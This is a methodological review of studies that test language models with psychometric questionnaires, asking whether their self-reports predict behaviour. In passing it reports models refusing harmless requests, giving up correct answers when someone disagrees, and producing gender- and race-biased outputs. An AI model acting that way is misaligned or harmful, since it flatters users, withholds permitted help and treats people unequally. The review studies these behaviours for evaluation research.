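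TRAIT's answers also depend heavily on the situation. For agreeableness, the models picked the high-trait reply in two or three of the five situations for 52% of the descriptions, whereas coin tosses would give 63%. The items seem to contribute separate information, which is doubtful for a rating scale on which the model can recognise the trait. But a few scenarios are a poor guide to a model's general level.

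Song and colleagues' rewritten items are a better match because they keep the response format, the keying and the intended trait. On average, a model's rankings on the old and new items correlated 0.72 for values and 0.65 for the five traits. These correlations are a little lower than those between the original questionnaires and their published short forms, which were 0.74 for values and 0.77 for traits. With only five traits, a correlation of 0.7 can result from one trait moving from first place to third. So the profiles changed somewhat but stayed broadly similar, and familiar wording can't have been their only source.

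Rewriting the items made answers within each scale less consistent, especially for the Big Five. This drop can't be attributed to the loss of memorised wording, because the new items are both unfamiliar and less obvious about what they measure. Testing a third version, unfamiliar but as obvious as the original, would separate the two explanations. If "is talkative" became "is chatty" and consistency stayed high, the drop would probably be due to the rewritten items being less obvious.

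In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models answered Lithuanian versions of questionnaires about work, and the researchers also asked them to recite the items. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, came close to the published wording for 4.7% of the items, and 22 models never did. Recall had a rank correlation of -0.04 with how closely a model's answers resembled people's. That correlation is weak evidence because the models hardly differed in recall, and the highest rates correspond to only two or three items out of 64. The low recall is better evidence than the correlation that the models weren't reciting.

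The models may still have memorised the content in English. GLM-5.1 listed items from the English version of the work-performance questionnaire in its attempt to reproduce the Lithuanian one. When the models answered for the same personas in both languages, their answers to individual items correlated 0.89 on average, and item averages differed by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between repeated runs in one language. Familiar English wording therefore didn't produce radically different answers, although the comparison changed the language as well as the familiarity of the wording, and the models were answering as personas.

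A new item can be used to test for memorisation only until it enters models' training data. TRAIT has been public since 2024, and Song and colleagues print all 84 rewritten items beside the originals in their appendix. Models trained on that appendix could learn both versions together. Researchers who want to repeat the comparison on future models will have to withhold some items from publication or keep writing new ones.

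### Applying the probes to the Thomas-Kilmann instrument

The Thomas-Kilmann instrument is copyrighted, but its content is available online. A public course site at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas hosts *Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (Variant)*, which contains 20 pairs of statements and the complete scoring sheet. Each of the five modes appears in 8 pairs, compared with 12 in the 30-pair test. Memorising this document would give a model both the wording of the statements and the mode each one counts towards.

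The five probes would need some changes. For item recall, the researcher should compare the model's answer with both the original and the variant, because pair 7 in one may not be pair 7 in the other.

The keyword probe would work badly, since "I try to find a compromise solution" is easy to complete even for a model that hasn't seen the test. A better probe would show the model one statement and ask which of four others the test pairs it with. All four should come from the same mode and be equally desirable, so that understanding the statements wouldn't help and a model that hadn't seen the test would be right about 25% of the time. The researcher would have to leave out statements with more than one partner, such as the compromise statement, which appears in three of the variant's 20 pairs.

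Random guessing would name the correct mode 20% of the time, but here too a high score would mostly show comprehension. A researcher could test memory of the scoring sheet more directly by leaving out the statements and asking which mode option B in pair 7 counts towards. In the variant, the answer is "compromising", which a model could not infer from the question. A model that was right far more than 20% of the time over all 40 options would almost certainly have learned the sheet. The same method would work for the Big Five Inventory, by asking whether item 21 is reverse-keyed without showing the item.

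The target probe would have to ask the model for a whole profile, because the five scores on the 30-pair test always add up to 30. The researcher could ask for 12 on competing, 9 on collaborating, 6 on compromising, 3 on avoiding and 0 on accommodating. A model that chose at random would average 6 on every mode and miss these targets by about 3.9 points per mode. A model that understood the statements could hit the targets exactly, even if it had never seen the test, by always choosing the statement whose mode had the higher target.

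To test whether any of this affects an ordinary score, researchers would again need unseen items. They could write new statements for each mode, match them on desirability as Kilmann and Thomas did, and give the model the old and new pairs with the normal instructions. Suppose a model chose collaborating in 11 of the 12 published pairs that offer it but in only 6 of 12 new ones, while people chose it about equally often in both sets. The model's score on the published pairs would then reflect its familiarity with the test more than how it handles conflict.

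## Whether scores predict behaviour in twenty-five models

A model's score can generalise to unseen items and still lack criterion validity, meaning that it predicts little about what the model does. *The Personality Illusion* found that models' Big Five scores failed to predict their choices in behavioural tasks. This may be because models are bad at describing themselves, or because the Big Five are the wrong traits to ask them about.

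Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, tried to separate these explanations in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and compared the models' answers with ratings of their behaviour. If these scores also failed to predict behaviour, traits borrowed from human psychology could not be the reason. The models are also unlikely to have memorised the items, because they were new.

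### Items about chatbot habits

The items cover 12 kinds of behaviour. Each kind has 20 statements, which the model rates from 1 to 5, and five scenarios with four possible responses. About half of the statements are reverse-keyed. One statement about length is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Contreras avoided words such as "always", which tend to produce identical answers, and wording that would make a model admit to a fault.

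In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements and kept the 100 that belonged clearly to one of five factors. The usual statistical rule suggested 19 factors, most of them small, but Contreras chose five because that solution was easier to interpret and replicated better.

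The factors from the first 15 runs closely matched those from the last 15. Since both halves come from the same models, the match shows that these models answer consistently, but a different set of models might produce different factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, on a measure where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

| Factor | What a high score is meant to indicate | Items | Reported alpha | Alpha if models differed only in a lean |
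|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 29 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgement | 26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 10 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

These alphas treat each model as one respondent. Across the 30 runs of a single model, alpha was mostly near zero. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from -0.41 to 0.19, although the model's average scores hardly changed between runs.

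### Scales without opposing items

The high alphas are weak evidence because all the items on each scale are scored in the same direction, as the last column of the table shows. According to the published scoring key, agreeing with any item lowers the score on responsiveness and deference and raises it on the other three scales. The original pool was balanced, but none of the five final scales is.

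Meyer and colleagues found that a tendency to agree or disagree can alone give such scales an excellent alpha. If models differed only in this tendency, and its variance equalled that of the noise in each answer, a scale of $k$ items would have an alpha of $k/(k+1)$. The values from this formula are all within about 0.02 of the reported alphas.

Some of the groupings are also hard to explain by the items' content. A model's boldness score rises if it agrees that it states things plainly without qualification, but also if it agrees that it reminds users that individual situations differ. Its responsiveness score rises if it denies doing only what the user asks, but also if it denies using its own judgement about what the user needs.

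Deference scores ranged only from 1.01 to 1.98. Contreras interprets this as every model rejecting a deferential description of itself, but a model scores low by agreeing with statements such as "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information", which most assistants would presumably accept.

A single response habit can't account for all five factors, because most of the scores correlate only weakly across models. The three clear correlations have the signs that such a habit would produce, including -0.63 between responsiveness and boldness. The scales probably mix real differences in self-description with a response habit. Contreras acknowledges that acquiescence may inflate the alphas, but notes that positively keyed and reverse-keyed items differ by at most 0.22 points on average. However, that average could be small even if some models strongly tend to agree with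 items and others to disagree.

### Ratings of 2,500 answers

Contreras measured behaviour with 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and had every model answer each one five times. In one verbosity request, a user asks only when the Roman Empire fell. In one deference request, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes.

A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 answers. They judged statements about the answers, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked", and the median number of ratings per model was 37. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also each rated all the answers except those from their own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

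| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | -0.18 |
| Guardedness | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | -0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
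| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences to predict, but self-reports mostly failed to predict them. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported score was two standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above average.

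Self-reports predicted behaviour no better when it was measured by counting features of the models' answers instead of using raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated 0.12 with average answer length and 0.26 with the number of disclaimers. Its correlation with offers of further help was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64).

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noise in the human ratings weakens any correlation with them. To estimate the noise, Contreras split each model's ratings into two random halves, correlated the two sets of averages across the models, and adjusted the result for the full number of ratings. Verbosity had a reliability of 0.31, which means that its two halves correlated at only about 0.18.

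The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904. If $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the estimated correlation without noise is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

The self-reported verbosity scores had a reliability of 0.994 between the two halves of the runs. The denominator is therefore $\sqrt{0.994\times0.31}$, or about 0.56, which is the highest correlation one could expect with such noisy ratings. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by 0.56 gives the corrected value of 0.71.

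The correction widens the confidence interval by the same factor as it increases the correlation. For verbosity, the interval runs from -0.18 to 0.70 before correction and from -0.32 to 1.26 after, though a correlation can't exceed 1. The corrected correlation of 0.71 is therefore a very rough estimate, especially since the reliability of 0.31 is also uncertain.

The correction doesn't remove a stable lean either, because a lean that persists across runs counts as reliable. In Meyer and colleagues' data, the lean accounted for at least 80% of the stable differences between models. If the same share applied here, and behaviour depended entirely on the remaining 20%, the score would correlate with behaviour at only $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Noise in the human ratings would reduce this to between 0.25 and 0.35. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that these scores predict behaviour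 poorly, but weaker evidence that models' answers contain no information about their behaviour.

One remedy would be to score the models on the 20 original statements about length, roughly half of which are reverse-keyed, and correlate that balanced score with the human ratings. Contreras has published the data.

### The results for verbosity and guardedness

Verbosity is the only factor on which self-report appears to track behaviour. Within individual requests, the correlation between self-reports and ratings averaged 0.22 and was positive for 13 of the 20. But much of the overall correlation depends on GPT-5.4 Nano, whose self-reported verbosity was 3.7 standard deviations below average and whose human rating was 1.8 below. The standardised scores in the published table give a correlation of 0.35 for all 25 models, slightly less than the reported 0.40, and 0.11 without GPT-5.4 Nano.

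Self-report seems to fail most clearly on guardedness, because people's ratings were most reliable there. Across all 20 requests the correlation was -0.14, and the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.16, or 0.21 after correction, so a strong positive link is unlikely. However, some requests, such as one about crocodiles and alligators, give a model little reason to be guarded. On the four requests that invite caution, such as one about magic mushrooms and depression, self-report correlated 0.35 with people's ratings, and the correlation was positive for each request. Contreras treats this as a hypothesis for later work, since the interval runs from -0.05 to 0.62, but it suggests that the overall correlation depends on the choice of requests.

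Twenty-five models are too few to show whether the other factors predict behaviour. The intervals for responsiveness and boldness reach 0.46 and 0.47, which would be nearly 0.7 after correction. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, and more if models from the same developer behave alike. The average correlation over the five factors is more precise, with an interval from -0.07 to 0.18, so a moderate average is unlikely with ratings of this quality.

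### Statements and scenarios

The models' scores on the two self-report formats, statements and scenarios, were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.07 across the same 12 kinds of behaviour. A model that rated itself as wordy was no more likely than others to choose the wordy response in a scenario.

The lean probably isn't the reason, because the original statements were balanced, which should cancel most of it. Meyer and colleagues found that balanced tests had an alpha of around zero across models, so little may remain once the lean is gone. Each behaviour also has only five scenarios, so one unusual scenario could change a model's rank. Whatever the reason, "self-reported verbosity" means different things in the two formats. Comparing the scenario scores with the human ratings would show whether choosing a concrete response predicts behaviour better than rating a general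 statement.

### Why agreement with model judges can mislead

Self-reported scores on the responsiveness scale correlated 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people. Researchers often use model judges because people are slower and more expensive, but with model judges alone, the scale would have looked fairly valid.

Suppose judges' ratings depend equally on the behaviour that people notice and on an independent preference for a certain assistant style. Suppose also that self-reports reflect only this style and people's ratings reflect only the behaviour. The judges' ratings then correlate at $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, with both self-reports and people's ratings, but self-reports and people's ratings don't correlate with each other. Adding judges with the same preference won't reveal the problem, because they will agree with one another.

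Contreras found some inconclusive evidence of such a shared preference. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. People rated only 300 answers, so their averages are noisier, and correcting for this raises 0.18 to 0.26. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the link between self-reports and judges' ratings.

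Judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges seem to have rated length itself, while people may consider a long answer appropriate if the question needs one. A study should compare judges' ratings with people's on a sample of the same answers before relying on the judges.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, a 2025 preprint published in 2026, Jung, Lutz and colleagues compared three established questionnaires with tasks that users might give a chatbot. They tested 17 models, mostly open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

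- **Sexism.** The models completed the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which includes the statement "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." They then wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers compared how often gender-stereotyped words appeared.
- **Racism.** The questionnaire was the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale. In the task, the models recommended neighbourhoods to pairs of users who differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether white users got the more prosperous ones.
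- **Morality.** The models completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and gave advice on dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. GPT-4o scored whether the advice supported the moral value in question.

Reliability was moderate. The models usually gave the same answers after small changes in wording or punctuation, but did so much less often when the researchers reversed the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were especially inconsistent. Scores on different questionnaires correlated as theory predicts, for example those on racism and sexism.

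None of the scores aligned with behaviour in the corresponding task. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that rejected the prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations. A company that used these questionnaires to avoid bias could therefore choose one of the most biased models.

The negative correlations don't show that rejecting sexist statements causes biased writing. Larger or more heavily trained models might recognise offensive statements more easily and also write more elaborate letters with more gendered words. Because the 17 models come from a few families, a difference of this kind between families could produce a strong correlation. The questionnaire and the task are also very different. A model could disagree that women seek power over men and still call Kelly "warm" and Joseph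 "ambitious". Jung and colleagues chose the tasks because research on people links them to the attitudes the questionnaire measures, but that link may not exist in models.

### Asking about one specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that such tests are too general. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a particular behaviour. The psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behaviour instead uses questions about the exact behaviour researchers want to predict. The questions cover the respondent's attitude, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. In people, intention correlates about 0.47 with behaviour.

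In their June 2026 paper, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and four tasks. In the risk task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, and the cards bring rewards or penalties. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, sees someone disagree and answers again. In the honesty task, it states its confidence in a factual answer and later reviews it. The fourth task is a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly the model links social groups with stereotypes.

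Each specific questionnaire covered one of two policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring to others when uncertain. The behaviour score measured how closely the model then followed that policy. Each model contributed about 54 observations per task, one for each policy under each of 27 combinations of settings.

| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
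|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 or less |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | -0.07 | 0.07 or less |
| Risk | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 or less |
| Implicit bias | -0.59 | -0.66 | No clear link |

Excluding implicit bias, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour when the model could still see them, which is close to the human figure. When the questions and tasks were in separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation over all the tasks. Assigned personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't restore their correlation with behaviour.

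The sycophancy results show that a questionnaire can change the behaviour it is supposed to predict. When the sycophancy test and the questionnaire were in separate conversations, the models abandoned their first answer 55% of the time. When the test followed questions about deferring when uncertain in the same conversation, they did so 43% of the time, and after questions about independent judgement they almost never did. Even a Big Five inventory, which doesn't mention disagreement, lowered the rate to 17%. A safety team that gave the questionnaire first and ran the test in the same conversation would underestimate how easily these models give in.

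### How much the specific questions predict

The correlations in the same conversation also look stronger than they are, because much of each one comes from the contrast between the two policies. Suppose a model always rates its intention to judge independently as 6 and its intention to defer as 4, and follows the first policy every time and the second 43% of the time. Its 54 observations fall on only two points, so the correlation is 1, even though neither its ratings nor its behaviour vary across the 27 settings.

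As a check, Kocielnik and colleagues took the difference in self-report between the two policies for each setting and correlated it with the difference in behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 for risk but fell to about zero (-0.02) for sycophancy. They don't consider the check suitable for honesty, because the two honesty policies aren't opposites. The risk task therefore has the firmest support, even though its original correlation was the weakest of the three positive ones.

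The honesty result in separate conversations depends on a few models. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the other eight had correlations of 0.15 or below. A few questions might usefully indicate how those three models handle confidence, but it would be unwise to assume the same of a new model.

The paper compares the negative correlation for implicit bias to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. A simpler explanation is that the models' stereotyped answers hardly changed between conversations, and the same answers would count as violating a policy of unbiased sorting but following a policy of quick, intuitive sorting. A model that endorses unbiased sorting more strongly will get a negative correlation without changing its behaviour at all, because its self-report is consistently wrong.

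### Differences between models and differences between settings

The positive and negative results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things. Contreras, and Jung and colleagues, tested whether a model that scores higher than other models also behaves differently from them. Kocielnik and colleagues mainly tested whether one model's behaviour changes along with its self-report when the policy or settings change. If a model's traits are stable, its Big Five scores will change little, so they are bound to correlate poorly with changes in its behaviour.

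Kocielnik and colleagues also compare the 11 models using each model's average. Answers to the specific questions had a positive but mostly weak link to behaviour on risk, sycophancy and honesty, and only the link for intention in the risk task was statistically significant. Among the Big Five traits, neuroticism predicted behaviour better here than in the main analysis, with higher-scoring models taking less risk. With 11 models and eight combinations of trait and task, that could easily be chance. These figures give little support to the researchers' suggestion that self-reports may help people choose between models.

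The studies also differ in how closely the questions match the behaviour measured. Turning over cards is a single, countable act, and the questionnaire describes that exact game. Contreras asked about general habits and measured them over 20 unrelated requests, while a sexism inventory has no questions about reference letters. The correlations tend to be larger where the match is closer, which fits the argument for specific questions, but the studies also differ in their models, their scoring and whether the model could see its earlier answers.

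A fairer comparison would change only the self-report questions. Researchers could ask each of the 25 models whether it would add background if someone asked when the Roman Empire fell, then start a new conversation, ask when it fell, and count the words in the answer. If the self-reports correlated with answer length well above the 0.12 that Contreras found for general verbosity, specific questions would have helped to distinguish between models. The self-reports would still save little work here, because asking a model about the Roman Empire takes no longer than asking what it would do.
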